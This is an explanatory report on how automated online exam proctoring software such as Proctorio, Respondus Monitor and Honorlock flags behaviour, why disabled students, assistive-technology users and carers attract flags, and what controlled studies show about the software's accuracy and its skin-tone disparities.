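# Automated exam proctoring and disabled students: why the software flags them and why accommodations often fail

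## How online exams are monitored, and what an accommodation is

Automated exam proctoring uses software to monitor students while they take online exams. The software records students through the webcam and microphone, usually records their screens as well, and marks, or "flags", moments that could point to cheating for a person to review afterwards. A flag means that something in the recording matched a pattern the software treats as suspicious, such as a face turned away from the screen or a voice in the background, but it does not establish that the student cheated.

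Many universities adopted this software in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic moved exams into students' homes, and its use has grown since. Disabled students have had particular trouble with it. Some cannot keep still or keep their eyes on a screen for an hour, some need to leave the room, and some use programs that read the questions aloud or enlarge the text. The software uses a camera feed and a log of the computer's activity, and it cannot reliably distinguish this behavior from cheating. A university can approve changes to the exam for such a student, called accommodations, but these help only if someone enters them in the exam settings and tells the person who reviews the flags.

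### One exam from login to outcome

Suppose a student takes a midterm at home for a university that uses Proctorio, an American company whose software runs as a browser extension. Proctorio's *Privacy Notice* (2026) describes what can happen at each stage of the exam. Each university chooses its own settings, so students elsewhere may go through only some of these steps.

Before the first question appears, the software tests the student's camera, microphone and screen recording and looks for a face in the webcam image. If the student fails the face check three times, a support agent opens a chat and can override the check. The university may also ask for proof of identity. In the simplest version, the student photographs an ID card with the webcam, and neither software nor an agent compares the card with the student. In stricter versions, software or an agent compares the card's photograph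 with the student's live face. The university can also ask for a room scan, which is a video of the student's surroundings, and for further scans of the desk during the exam.

Proctorio can record video, sound, the screen and web traffic throughout the exam. It can also block other websites, downloads and copying. Face detection checks whether the camera shows a face, and whether it shows more than one. Gaze detection estimates whether the student is looking away from the screen. The software also logs head movement, sounds, dropped internet connections and the time the student spends on each question. An optional feature called Continuity Check measures the positions of the eyes and mouth at the start and compares them with the face on camera at intervals, to catch one person taking over from another. A university can set it to pause the exam on a mismatch, or to end the exam after a warning.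 With either setting, the software can interrupt a student before anyone has looked at the recording.

After the student submits, the university gets a report that lists the flagged moments beside the recording, marked green, yellow or red according to levels the university has chosen. Products of this kind often add a suspicion score, a number or rank that combines a student's flags. At the university's request, the report can also compare a student with the rest of the class and identify students who took unusually long on a question, as students with extra time would be expected to do.

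Proctorio encrypts the recordings so that only the university can play them, and it leaves every judgement about the student to the university. The instructor, or someone else the university has approved, can dismiss the flags, ask the student about them, or refer the matter to the university's misconduct process. During a dispute at one medical school, the digital-rights group EFF pointed out that a finding of misconduct leaves a permanent mark on a student's transcript and can make it harder to get a hospital residency. Administrators there had based their cheating cases on computer log data, not proctoring flags.

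### Who or what is watching

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) divides online proctoring into three types. In live proctoring, a person watches the student in real time. In recorded proctoring, a person reviews the video and logs later. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious events and a person reviews them. The division is useful, but few of the large products fit only one type.

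Respondus Monitor comes closest to the purely automated type. It adds webcam recording to LockDown Browser, a separate Respondus program that stops students from printing, copying or opening anything else during an exam. Respondus describes Monitor as fully automated. No proctor watches the student during the exam, and the instructor receives the flagged events afterwards.

According to University of Arkansas' *What is Honorlock?*, a live proctor opens a chat with the student only if Honorlock's software flags suspicious behaviour. Like Proctorio, Honorlock leaves the final decision to its customer. ProctorU, now part of Meazure Learning, has sold live sessions since 2008, and University of Florida's *Online Proctoring* describes one proctor watching three to five students at a time. Meazure Learning also sells Record+, with "unlimited capacity", while its live sessions are limited to about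 30,000 a day. Its privacy policy of May 2026 covers facial recognition, keystroke patterns, and recordings of the screen, camera and microphone, so its live proctors may work alongside a good deal of software.

ExamSoft, which makes the exam program Examplify, is best known in law. *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes a graduate who took a state bar exam under ExamSoft's remote monitoring.

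A disabled student can explain their behavior to a live proctor during the exam, though the proctor may reject the explanation. Under fully automated proctoring, the explanation has to wait until someone opens the report, which may never happen.

### How widely universities use these products

Respondus reports that 1,500 universities use Respondus Monitor, for tens of millions of exams a year. Its *Prevent Cheating During Online Exams* gives a larger figure of 70 million assessments a year, but that count combines Monitor with LockDown Browser, which uses no webcam on its own.

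At Northern Illinois University (NIU), 9,003 students used LockDown Browser in spring 2025, and 2,496 of them, a little over a quarter, also used Monitor. But webcam monitoring there has been growing. The university counted 23,674 Monitor sessions in 2023, 37,949 in 2024, and 32,250 in 2025 by November, with the autumn term still running.

Proctorio's growth has outlasted the pandemic. The company's *Authenticity and Integrity Are at the Heart of What We Do* reports more than 4 million exams for 2019, more than 20 million for 2020 and more than 30 million a year as of 2026. Meazure Learning's *Exam Delivery Software You Can Trust* reports 6.3 million exams a year, but that total may include in-person exams because the company also runs test centres. These are counts of exams, not students, and one student may sit a dozen.

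The software is no longer used only at home. Rutgers' *September 2026 Respondus Lockdown Training Series* (2026) advertises a session on Monitor's support for a second camera, its detection of handheld devices, and its use for in-class tests and pop-up testing centres. Students who avoid online courses may therefore still encounter it.

### What an accommodation is and who arranges it

An accommodation is a change to how a student takes an exam, made so that the result reflects what the student knows and not the disability. In the UK it is called a "reasonable adjustment". An accommodation does not have to make the exam easier, and US colleges may refuse a change that would waive an essential academic requirement or alter the nature of the course.

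*Education Could Improve Information on Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for the US Congress, describes how a student gets an accommodation. American school districts are responsible for finding and assessing disabled children, but college students have to come forward, supply documents and make the request themselves. This can be slow and expensive. Disability staff put the cost of an evaluation at between $1,000 and more than $3,000, and one college GAO visited generally wanted evaluations of learning disabilities to be no more than five years old. The campus disability office decides each request individually, and the instructor then has to carry out the decision.

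Instructors generally learn which accommodations a student will get, but may never learn why. One disability official told GAO that they remind students they don't have to tell professors what type of disability they have, because some professors respond by disputing the approval, especially for mental health conditions. This protects the student's privacy, but an instructor reviewing an exam recording may know that a student gets extra time and not know why the same student rocks in the chair or keeps looking at the ceiling.

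Extra time is the most common request, according to the faculty GAO spoke to. It fits online exams fairly well because it mostly means changing a timer. But a longer exam also makes a longer recording, which gives the software more chances to flag something, and one student told Kwapisz and colleagues that she hurried through her exams partly to avoid this.

Breaks, food and medication fit much less well, because the university has approved behavior that proctoring is meant to detect. Brown and colleagues describe Courtney Bergan, who has post-traumatic stress disorder, low vision and a connective-tissue disorder, and who took the law school admission test through ProctorU. Bergan had approval for extra time and for breaks to use the toilet, eat and take medication. The live remote proctor refused the breaks and told Bergan to stay in view of the camera. By the last section, Bergan needed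 the toilet so badly that they were clicking through answers just to finish. Having a live proctor therefore doesn't guarantee that an accommodation will be honored.

Other students need assistive technology, such as screen readers, magnifiers and dictation software, which has to run alongside exam software designed to block other programs. Some take the exam in a separate room, often at a campus testing centre where disability staff supervise instead of the instructor. Where there is no such centre, the arrangement depends on whether the instructor is willing to make it. GAO spoke to a student who dropped a course because the professor would not schedule an exam with extra time in another location. An accommodation can also change the monitoring. One of the students Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed could not concentrate because they kept thinking about who was watching, and got permission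 through the disability office to take exams without the video.

### How many students this concerns

GAO estimated that 21 per cent of American undergraduates, about 3.5 million people, had a disability in 2020, up from 11 per cent in 2004. The Maryland Higher Education Commission was still citing the same round of federal data in 2026. An estimated 69 per cent of these students had a behavioural or emotional condition, such as depression or attention deficit disorder, as their main disability, and someone reviewing a video would not recognise most of these conditions by sight.

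Most students with a disability do not tell their college. NCES, the statistics arm of the US Department of Education, published a study of people who had been ninth-graders in 2009. *Use of Supports Among Students With Disabilities and Special Needs in College* (2022) reports that 37 per cent of those who had a disability while in college in 2016 had informed the college. Of those who had, 85 per cent at four-year colleges received some accommodation or service, compared with 57 per cent at two-year colleges. GAO's estimate is that about 21 in 100 undergraduates have a disability. If the same 37 per cent of them informed their college, colleges would know about 8 of those 21. This figure is rough because the two surveys define disability differently, but the definitions could not account for the whole gap.

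There is no good national count of students registered as having a disability. McNeely and Blankstein (2025), in *Collecting Additional Data on Students with Disabilities in IPEDS*, explain that the federal data system asks a college for the exact share of its undergraduates who are registered only if that share is above 3 per cent. They consider the results of little use for research.

The British figure is close to the American survey estimate, but it counts only students who have disclosed a disability. In 2022–23 there were 441,600 of them, or 20 per cent of domestic students, according to Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK students report disability, true total likely higher* (2024).

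If most disabled students never register, as in the American figures, then most of those whom the software flags because of a disability probably have no accommodation. Better handling of approved accommodations would not help them.

### Stimming, medical needs and caring

Stimming is repeated movement or sound, such as flapping the hands, rocking or humming. It is common among autistic people and people with ADHD, and often helps them manage their feelings or hold their attention. Suppressing it takes effort. One student with ADHD told Kwapisz and colleagues about trying to sit still and look straight at the screen during a monitored exam. Anxiety about the monitoring made the student's flapping and foot movements worse, and the student then worried about what the people watching must think. This is one person's account, but it describes a loop in which monitoring increases the behaviour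 that draws flags.

Many students also move, speak or look away for reasons unrelated to stimming. Someone with diabetes may have to eat or check their blood sugar. Another student in the same interviews would fetch pain relief during an exam, hold it up to the camera, explain aloud, and sometimes email the instructor afterwards to be safe. Carers can be flagged too. Kwapisz and colleagues cite a *New York Times* interview with a student who took exams at home during the pandemic while looking after younger siblings, and whose proctoring software flagged the children's noise.

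The law treats these students differently. US disability law protects people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, which covers many medical conditions. A parent with a toddler in the next room has no impairment, and so generally has nothing to register with a disability office. It still makes sense to consider these students together, because a glance to the side looks the same to the software whether the cause is an eye condition or a crying baby. They have different remedies afterwards, and carers usually have the weakest one.

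Different sources of evidence on proctoring and accommodations answer different questions. Software manuals show what a product can flag, controlled tests show how accurately it does so under set conditions, and exam records show how often flags arise and what reviewers make of them. Interviews and individual complaints show what goes wrong and how it affects the student, but not how often it happens. For example, college disability staff told GAO that proctoring tools had flagged students who could not focus on a screen without breaks. This establishes that staff had met the problem, but GAO spoke to only 39 people in all, far too few to tell how common it is. Legal rulings set out what universities must do, and campus set-up guides show what universities tell their instructors to do, but what happens on the day of the exam may differ.

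## What the software manuals say gets flagged

Proctorio, Respondus and Honorlock do not publish the formulas behind their flags and scores. But their guides, and those that universities write for instructors, describe much of the process, including how a glance away from the screen can become a flag and then part of a student's score.

### From a webcam frame to a score

The software first looks for a face in a single webcam image, called a frame. Proctorio repeats this check throughout the exam and, according to the University of Michigan's *Proctorio Incident Log*, analyses each frame against the instructor's chosen settings. A frame with no face, or with several, can count as an incident.

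If the software detects one face, some products then estimate where the head or eyes point. Because everyone blinks and glances around, the software generally waits until the behaviour has lasted for some time before flagging it. Respondus flags a student as "Missing from Frame" when its software could not detect the student "for a period of time", and Proctorio refers to looking away for an extended period. Neither company says how many seconds this is, so a student whose tic turns their head for half a second cannot know whether it will be flagged.

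The software then adds the incident to a log. Proctorio groups neighbouring frames with the same incident into one entry, and the instructor can click the entry to jump to that moment in the recording.

Finally, the software combines the incidents into a score, using a weight for each type of incident that sets how much it counts. YouTestMe, a smaller company, publishes more about this step than the large ones do. It sorts its measurements into browser, face, audio, network and keyboard groups, and every measurement has a weight of 1 unless the customer changes it.

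Suppose a product multiplies the percentage of the exam that a student spends on a behaviour by that behaviour's weight, which is 2 for looking away and 5 for leaving the seat. A student who looks away to read a hidden phone for 4 per cent of the exam scores 8. A student with ADHD who looks at the ceiling for 12 per cent of it scores 24, and a student who goes to the toilet for 8 per cent of it scores 40. The instructor can clear the student who went to the toilet by setting the weight for leaving the seat to zero. But any weight above zero for looking away will give the student with ADHD a higher score than the student who cheated, because the weight is the same whatever the reason for looking away.

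### How software estimates where a student is looking

Researchers were building such systems before the pandemic. *Automated Online Exam Proctoring* (Atoum, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes one that used a webcam and a second camera worn by the student. The software estimated the student's gaze and checked identity, speech, visible text and the programs open on the computer. A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples) used these results to judge whether the student was cheating. The worn camera helps because it turns with the student's head and films whatever is in front of it. Students at home normally have only a webcam, so the software has to work out where they are looking from the face alone.

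The software usually estimates gaze by marking points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and comparing their positions with a model of a typical face. If the tip of the nose has moved towards one ear, the head has turned. The position of the iris between the corners of the eye gives the direction of the eyes relative to the head, and adding this to the head's direction gives the estimated gaze. Glare on glasses can hide the iris, and some designs then use the head's direction alone. A student whose eyes point in different directions, as with a squint, does not fit the model well.

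A laptop screen 31 centimetres wide, seen from 60 centimetres away, extends about 15 degrees to either side of its centre. A sheet of notes 10 centimetres beyond the edge of the screen is about 23 degrees from the centre. The software therefore has to distinguish a glance at the edge of the screen from a glance at the notes by a difference of about 8 degrees.

How far a student has to turn to read the screen also depends on viewing distance. A student with low vision who leans in to 25 centimetres has to turn about 32 degrees to read the edge of the same screen. The same turn by someone sitting 60 centimetres away would mean looking more than 20 centimetres past the edge, so software that did not allow for distance could mistake the low-vision student's reading for looking away. The manuals give no error rates for any of this, so evidence on accuracy has to come from controlled tests.

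Companies measure gaze because a student who looks away may be reading something. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes searching a long recording for such moments as tedious for proctors, and presents a tool that lets them move between frames in which the test taker looks in a similar direction. That saves time, but if the student was looking at something outside the picture, the proctor still cannot see whether it was a textbook or a blank wall.

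### Whether the products track eyes

Proctorio has described this feature in different ways. In a set of answers to common criticisms, Proctorio (2020) said it used gaze detection, not facial recognition, to see whether a student was looking away for an extended period. A few pages later, in reply to a question about students whose eyes move a lot, the company wrote that it "does not track eye movements". Five months later, a Proctorio (2021) guide for exam administrators said the software automatically analyses video "for head & eye movements".

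Proctorio's current *Frequently Asked Questions* page repeats the denial. It adds that Proctorio may use facial detection to make sure students don't look away for long, and that this only detects a face interacting with the exam window. But the same page mentions algorithms for "face and gaze detection", which run if the administrator turns on certain settings.

These statements are compatible if "tracking eye movements" means following the pupils from moment to moment and "gaze detection" means registering that a face has been turned away for a while. Proctorio does not explicitly make this distinction, and the 2021 guide does refer to eyes. The difference matters most to students with nystagmus, a condition that causes repeated involuntary eye movements. If the software uses only head position, those movements should not lead to flags, although some people with nystagmus also hold their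 head at an angle to see better. If the software also uses the eyes, the movements themselves might be flagged.

ExamRoom's *Remote Proctoring* page advertises eye-gaze tracking, detection of body movement and mouth opening, lip reading, and alerts when a student moves away from the webcam. Proctor360's *Gaze Tracking* acknowledges that people look away to think, and that disability or the position of a screen can cause innocent glances. It recommends treating gaze as a reason for a person to review the recording, not as proof of misconduct.

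Respondus lists no flag for gaze, but notes that its list is incomplete. Its software may still flag a student who looks away, because face detection becomes less reliable as the face turns from the camera.

### How instructors set Proctorio's weights

In Proctorio, instructors decide how much each behaviour counts. In the version that Ohio University introduced for all its users in July 2026, sliders called Frame Metrics set the weight of each behaviour, and tiles called Exam Metrics turn on comparisons with other students, according to the university's *Getting Started With Proctorio (Instructors)*. Oregon State University's *Proctorio Gradebook Guidance* explains that moving a slider towards green makes a behaviour count for less, and towards red for more.

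Proctorio offers presets, so few instructors are likely to set every slider by hand. Temple University's *Best Practices* advises instructors to use the "Recommended" preset and not to customise the weights until they understand them. Taft College's *Guide for Selecting Settings for Proctorio* (2020) suggests the "Moderate" preset and, if the instructor changes anything, raising the weight on "Navigating Away" and "Leaving the Room". Raising those weights would make the use of other programs and toilet breaks count for more.

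Proctorio emphasises that its customers decide what gets flagged. Its *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* states that the suspicion level is zero by default, so nobody gets a flag unless the administrator changes the settings. But an instructor who picks a preset turns on a group of weights at once, with values that Proctorio has chosen. According to the University of Michigan's *Proctorio Flag New Windows or Tabs*, most of the presets give leaving the exam page a weight above zero.

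Instructors can also change the weights after the exam, and Proctorio then recalculates every score. Oregon State tells instructors that if the software has flagged all their students because of noise at home, they can lower the weight for audio levels until only a few scores seem to need review. This is a sensible way to reduce flags on students who were not cheating, but it also means that the same recording can produce a high or low suspicion level depending on a setting the student never sees.

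The score may once have affected exams in progress. Taft College's guide describes an option called Intelligent Scan, which asked students to film their surroundings again as their suspicion level rose. Proctorio now says that desk scans come at random intervals and that the exam clock keeps running during them. Under the older option, a student who moved a lot because of a disability could have lost time to extra scans.

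Proctorio tells administrators that its flags call for a closer look and are "not an indication of the likelihood of an integrity violation". But its review page lists students from highest to lowest suspicion level, and an instructor will probably assume the order is meaningful. The page ranks someone first even when nobody in the class has cheated.

Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* also responds to the charge that the company's software discriminates against neurodivergent students, such as those with autism or ADHD. It argues that these students can take exams in a quiet place of their choice, and that the settings can be adjusted to suit the individual. As evidence, it cites Rom Delacroix of the University of Tampa's nursing school, who observed that students with ADHD got better marks when they used Proctorio. The company gives no figures. Even if the pattern is real, a student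 could get good marks in a quiet bedroom and still be flagged for moving around.

### Comparison with the rest of the class

Proctorio can also flag a student for being different from classmates, and calls these differences "abnormalities". The guides differ on which measurements the comparison covers. In Temple's guide and Oregon State University's *Proctorio Automated Proctoring* (2021), the Frame Metrics are just weights and only the Exam Metrics compare students. In Cal State Fullerton's *Proctorio Gradebook Overview*, the Frame Metrics compare students too. Ohio University's guide, the most recent, matches Temple's and Oregon State's, so the product probably works that way now.

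It is also unclear how much a student has to differ from other test takers to be flagged. Proctorio wrote in 2020 that it flagged behaviour for "stark irregularity" compared with other attempts, a phrase that no longer appears in its answers. Temple refers to statistically significant differences. Cal State Fullerton's guide describes the software highlighting students whose behaviour differs only slightly from the rest.

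In this invented example, the software counts how often students turn their heads during an exam. One student's classmates average 6 turns every ten minutes, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 3. If the counts follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the classmates make between 3 and 9 turns in ten minutes.

One student has Tourette syndrome, which causes tics, sudden movements or sounds that are hard to hold back. The student makes 18 turns every ten minutes, 12 more than the average. The standard deviation is 3, so the student is 4 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 30,000 would be that far above the average.

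That figure is the chance that a student without tics would move this much, not the chance that this student is innocent. This student does move an unusual amount, but has not cheated. A classmate who takes two long looks at a hidden phone might have a count well below the average and not stand out.

The result also depends on the rest of the class. If the classmates had turned less, with an average of 3 turns and a standard deviation of 1.5, the same student would have been 10 standard deviations above the average without moving any differently.

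In a small class, one extreme student can noticeably raise both the average and the standard deviation if the class figures include that student's own count. In a class of ten, nobody can then be more than 3 standard deviations above the average, however much they move. According to Cal State Fullerton's guide, the software needs more than three attempts before it compares students. With four attempts, the limit is about 1.7 standard deviations. Oregon State suggests that these comparisons may help in large classes but not in small ones.

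The real formulas are not public, and Proctorio may use something more complex than this. But any method that flags students for differing from their classmates will tend to flag those whose disability makes them move, speak or work differently.

Accommodations can make a student stand out. The Exam Metrics that Taft College recommends include "Exam Duration", which extra time affects, and "Start & End Times", which will differ from the rest of the class's if a student takes the exam on another day.

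Taft also recommends "Exam Collusion", which Temple describes as highlighting students who took the exam at the same time on the same network. That would also describe disabled students whom a university has seated together in its testing centre. How often this happens depends on which comparisons are turned on. *How to understand the proctoring report*, a Proctorio guide for customers of the practice-test company MeasureUp, lists only the technical comparisons as on by default, and Temple's guide includes Exam Collusion among those.

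### How Respondus Monitor flags missing faces

Respondus Monitor depends heavily on finding a face. Besides "Missing from Frame", it has flags for several people in the frame and for a different person from the one who started. "Low Face Detection" means the software could not detect a face for a significant part of the exam. Respondus lists what makes detection less reliable: a face turned away or cropped by the edge of the picture, hands on the face, very low light, light from behind, baseball caps and highly reflective glasses. It also advises students not to take exams lying on a bed or couch, which some students with chronic pain or fatigue may need to do.

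During the exam, the software can interrupt with an alert about poor lighting, the camera's position or a face it cannot find. Students can choose not to see that alert again, but the software flags this choice, so a student with ADHD who turns off alerts to concentrate would add a flag to the report. The software also flags equipment problems, including a dropped internet connection or a disconnected webcam.

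Respondus calls its suspicion score Review Priority and reports it as low, medium or high. The score is based on webcam video, computer and network data, and how the student interacts with the exam. Respondus applies "weights and other adjustments" to the flags but does not give their values.

Instructors choose one of three sensitivity levels rather than setting each weight separately, as they can in Proctorio. Standard, the default, is meant for students who face the camera and mostly look at the screen. Strict adds a flag called "Partially Missing from Frame" for when the eyes or part of the face are out of the picture. Relaxed depends less on detecting a face and more on detecting a person somewhere in the frame, but it still flags an empty chair.

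Respondus designed the Relaxed level mainly for exams in which students may use notes or books. It would also suit a student who rocks, leans in to read or looks away to think. An instructor can change the level after the exam, and the scores and rankings update immediately. Grand Valley State University's *Sensitivity Levels for Respondus Monitor Proctoring Results* (2024, last modified June 2026) gives the same instructions.

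Respondus has changed what it tells instructors about errors. An older version of its guide, which survives as University of Central Arkansas' *Respondus Monitor*, states that there are more "false positives" than "true positives" and that flags relying on face detection are often incorrect. The current guide has no such comparison. It defines false positives and states that Respondus aims to reduce them as far as possible. Face detection may have improved, or the company may simply have reworded the guide. Neither version gives an error rate, so the change is weak evidence for either explanation.

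Respondus also uses "false positive" narrowly. Its example is a student whom the software marks as missing while the student's face is clearly visible. If a student with Crohn's disease leaves to use the toilet, a "missing" flag is correct by that standard, although the student has done nothing wrong. Better face detection would remove the errors Respondus counts but would not prevent flags like this one.

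### Honorlock's flags and exam rules

Austin Peay State University's *AI Requests & Flags* lists four triggers for Honorlock's software: it detects no face, it detects several faces, the student moves away from the exam window, or it picks up certain spoken keywords, such as "Ok Google".

The same document assigns risk levels to what live proctors may see. Background noise is low risk, while headphones and being partly out of view are medium risk. Leaving the testing area, "frequently looking to the side" and interacting with another person are high risk. A student who looks sideways out of habit, or a parent who turns to quiet a child, would be rated high risk. Using a mobile phone counts as "confirmed academic dishonesty", which could be a serious problem for a student with diabetes, since many continuous glucose monitors show their readings on a phone.

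University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock* guide, updated in December 2025, openly connects flags with disability. If a student leaves the seat to stretch, take a break, use a medical device or go to the toilet, the instructor may get a notice that the student's face was "not clearly visible". The notice has the same wording in each case, so it does not distinguish a student checking an insulin pump from one looking for a textbook.

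Honorlock also applies standard rules unless an instructor relaxes them. According to the University of Minnesota's *Honorlock* guide, students must sit at a desk with their face in view, and may not take breaks, leave the room, use headphones or lie down. The instructor can permit breaks, headphones or background noise by ticking a box for each. Religious headwear is always allowed without any action from the instructor, but there is no such automatic exception for a medical need.

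One of these boxes also changes the flagging. If the instructor allows an open book, notes or scratch paper, Honorlock makes its face sensor less sensitive so that it does not flag students for looking down. A student who looks down because of a disability gets this adjustment only if the instructor allows those materials.

Honorlock's software searches the room-scan video for faces, writing, phones and speech, and a live proctor checks what it finds. The proctor can dismiss a face in a portrait, for example, without stopping the exam, which keeps some of the software's mistakes from reaching the instructor. To recognise mistaken flags for behaviour, however, the proctor needs to know about the student's circumstances. Minnesota tells instructors that live proctors use the exam's written instructions to decide what is allowed.

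### How assistive technology sets off flags

Assistive programs run alongside the exam and may also use keyboard shortcuts, speak aloud or send the text of the questions to another program. Exam security is meant to prevent these behaviors.

A screen reader is a program that reads the contents of the screen aloud for blind users and some users with dyslexia. Blind users control it from the keyboard, often with key combinations. Ohio State University's *Accessibility in Honorlock* explains that Honorlock's hotkey detection blocks certain key combinations, and that trying one blurs the screen and adds a flag. The university warns that this may affect assistive technology shortcuts. Honorlock's ID and room check can also be hard to complete with a screen reader, because the student hears nothing to confirm that a scan has worked.

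If a screen reader plays through the computer's speakers, the microphone picks up a voice, but using headphones breaks one of Honorlock's standard rules. Wisconsin–Madison tells instructors about both conflicts and asks them to confirm by email what each student may do. A blind student has no reason to face the screen, so may also get a face-detection flag.

Students with low vision may enlarge the text or use a second, bigger monitor. Honorlock does not work well above 200 per cent magnification, according to Ohio State. University guides to Honorlock differ on second monitors. Wisconsin–Madison permits them if both screens show the same picture, and expects this to be enough for most students who need magnification. The University of Florida's *Honorlock Explanation of Proctoring Options* tells instructors that students will have to disconnect any extra display.

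Opening a separate program can also get a student flagged in Proctorio and Respondus. When Proctorio records the screen and leaving the exam page has a weight above zero, the software flags the student each time they open another program. Michigan's example is Word, but a separate magnifier or dictation window could have the same effect. Respondus flags any attempt to switch applications by keyboard or swipe. If a university has blocked downloads in Proctorio, trying to download something suspends the exam and leaves a flag for a "suspicious ending", according to Utah Valley University's *Proctorio Lock Down Settings Guide*. A student who tried to save the questions and open them in a reading program could have their exam suspended this way.

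Students who use dictation software or control a computer by voice may talk throughout an exam. Honorlock's keyword detection targets phrases that wake a voice assistant, and a student using voice control may need to say those phrases.

Students who dictate also type less. Proctorio tracks "keystroke anomalies" to determine whether the student is consistently interacting with the exam, not to identify people by how they type. In 2020 the company explained this as checking whether the student was pressing keys. A student who dictates every answer may press very few, and Proctorio does not state whether its software makes allowances for that.

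### Ordinary causes of flags

Universities tell students and staff that innocent behaviour can lead to flags. Chico State's *Proctorio Student FAQ* (updated September 2026) lists accessibility needs, technical problems and normal behaviour among the causes. University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* warns that movement can set off "false flags", particularly when students look up and down at their notes. Proctorio says that subtle movements are unlikely to lead to flags, and that a reviewer can dismiss any that occur.

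The table matches common disabilities, medical needs and caring duties to flags and rules in the guides. Some of these links come from the guides, and others are inferences from how the flag works. Whether a flag appears in a given exam depends on the settings.

| Cause | What the software or proctor may pick up | Flag or rule it can match | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | Fidgeting, looking around, getting up | Movement flags in Proctorio; "frequently looking to the side" in Honorlock's live proctoring | Inferred from University of Pittsburgh and Austin Peay State University |
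| Autism | Rocking, humming, a face turned from the camera | Audio levels in Proctorio; "Missing from Frame" in Respondus | Inferred from Oregon State University and Respondus |
| Tics | Sudden head turns, words or sounds | Movement and audio flags in Proctorio | Inferred from University of Pittsburgh and Oregon State University |
| Low vision | A face very close to the camera, partly out of the picture | "Partially Missing from Frame" on Respondus's Strict level; camera-position alerts | Inferred from Respondus |
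| Nystagmus | Involuntary eye movements, a tilted head | Gaze flags, if the product uses the eyes | Inferred from Proctorio |
| Screen reader | Keyboard shortcuts, a synthetic voice, headphones | Hotkey detection and the headphone rule in Honorlock | Ohio State University; University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Magnifier | A second monitor, or another program beside the exam | Single-display rule in Honorlock; "Navigating Away" in Proctorio | University of Wisconsin–Madison for monitors; inferred from University of Michigan for programs |
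| Dictation | Constant speech, few key presses | Spoken keywords in Honorlock; keystroke anomalies in Proctorio | Inferred from Austin Peay State University and Proctorio |
| Reading aloud | A voice in the room | Instructor's restrictions on talking in Honorlock; audio levels in Proctorio | University of Wisconsin–Madison; inferred from Oregon State University |
| Glucose monitor | Looking down, leaving the seat, picking up a phone | "Face not clearly visible" and the phone rule in Honorlock | University of Wisconsin–Madison for medical devices; inferred from University of Minnesota for phones |
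| Toilet break | An empty chair | "Face not clearly visible" in Honorlock; "Missing from Frame" in Respondus; "Leaving the Room" in Proctorio | University of Wisconsin–Madison; inferred from Respondus and Taft College |
| Child entering the room | A second face, another voice, a parent turning away | "Multiple persons in Frame" in Respondus; "Multi-Face" in Proctorio; "interacting with other people" in Honorlock's live proctoring | Respondus for other people in view; inferred from Taft College and Austin Peay State University |

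## What controlled tests have shown

To measure how often flags are right, researchers need either an exam in which they know who cheated or recordings they can check themselves. Few such studies exist. The main independent ones tested software from the early years of the pandemic, and apparently nobody has compared disabled and non-disabled students under the same software.

### Whether the software catches cheating

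*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty paid volunteers, all computer science students, sat an exam under Proctorio. The researchers asked six to cheat using technical methods of their own devising, and five to answer honestly but act nervously by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

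Proctorio gave each recording a suspicion level from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as high. On the default settings, none of the 24 honest students or six cheaters reached 60. The two highest levels, 51 and 49, belonged to honest students, and the highest level for a cheater was 48. The researchers also tried settings designed to expose the known cheaters, but some honest students' recordings also rose above 60 under those settings.

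The clean result for honest students on the default settings is weaker evidence than it looks. If Proctorio wrongly picked out 45 per cent of all nervous students, it would still pick out none in a group of five about one time in 20. Someone acting nervous can also stop at any moment, which a student with tics can't do. Students with a low suspicion level can still be flagged. Staff who reviewed the recordings noted that the software had flagged some students "a lot for looking away" because they were restless or were working out an answer on paper.

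The cheaters' success also doesn't show how often Proctorio would catch an average cheater, because there were only six of them and, as computer science students, they were unusually skilled. The researchers asked them to use technical methods because an earlier informal trial suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect cheat sheets at all.

Proctorio objected to the small sample. According to Motherboard, a technology news site, a company spokesperson pointed to three other studies with more students from a wider range of subjects. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes Motherboard's reply that none of the three was a controlled experiment or tried to find out whether proctoring catches cheaters. In more recent evidence from the company, *A Case Study on Score Distributions and Remote Proctoring* (2026), Basil and Rockmael report that near-perfect quiz scores at two California colleges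 spread out once proctoring began. Proctoring may well have deterred some cheating, but the scores can't show whether the software flagged the right students.

In a study of real exams, Respondus Monitor also gave a low rating to most of the students who seemed to be cheating. Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, collected the software's reports on 357 students at the University of Louisville, from one exam in each of four large science and technology courses in autumn 2020. They watched the recordings of 298 students and found possible cheating in 12. The software had rated eight of the 12 as low priority for review, two as medium and two as high. The cheating was not proven, and because the researchers counted repeatedly looking off camera as a sign of it, the 12 could include someone who looks away because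 of a disability.

### Whether some groups get more flags

The Louisville researchers were mainly interested in skin tone, race and sex. One of them rated each student's photograph against a chart of skin tones, and a second rated 40 of the photographs as a check. The two gave the same rating only 47 per cent of the time, so the team merged the chart's six categories into three. That gave 41 students with darker skin, 187 with medium skin and 129 with lighter skin.

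Students with darker skin got an average of 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.91 for medium skin and 1.19 for lighter skin. The software detected a face for 78 per cent of the exam for students with darker skin and 92 per cent for those with lighter skin. Men and women differed little overall, but women with darker skin had the worst results on most measures. In the recordings, the groups did not differ significantly in apparent cheating, noise or moving out of the picture. Students with darker or medium skin more often had a light behind or beside them, but the researchers thought this difference too small to explain the gap in flags.

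Some products also use face recognition, which checks whether two images show the same person. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) identified the face-recognition program inside Examplify and ran it on four existing photograph collections. On average, it failed to match two photographs of the same person 11.47 per cent of the time. In an exam, such a failure could stop a student from starting or flag the recording for review.

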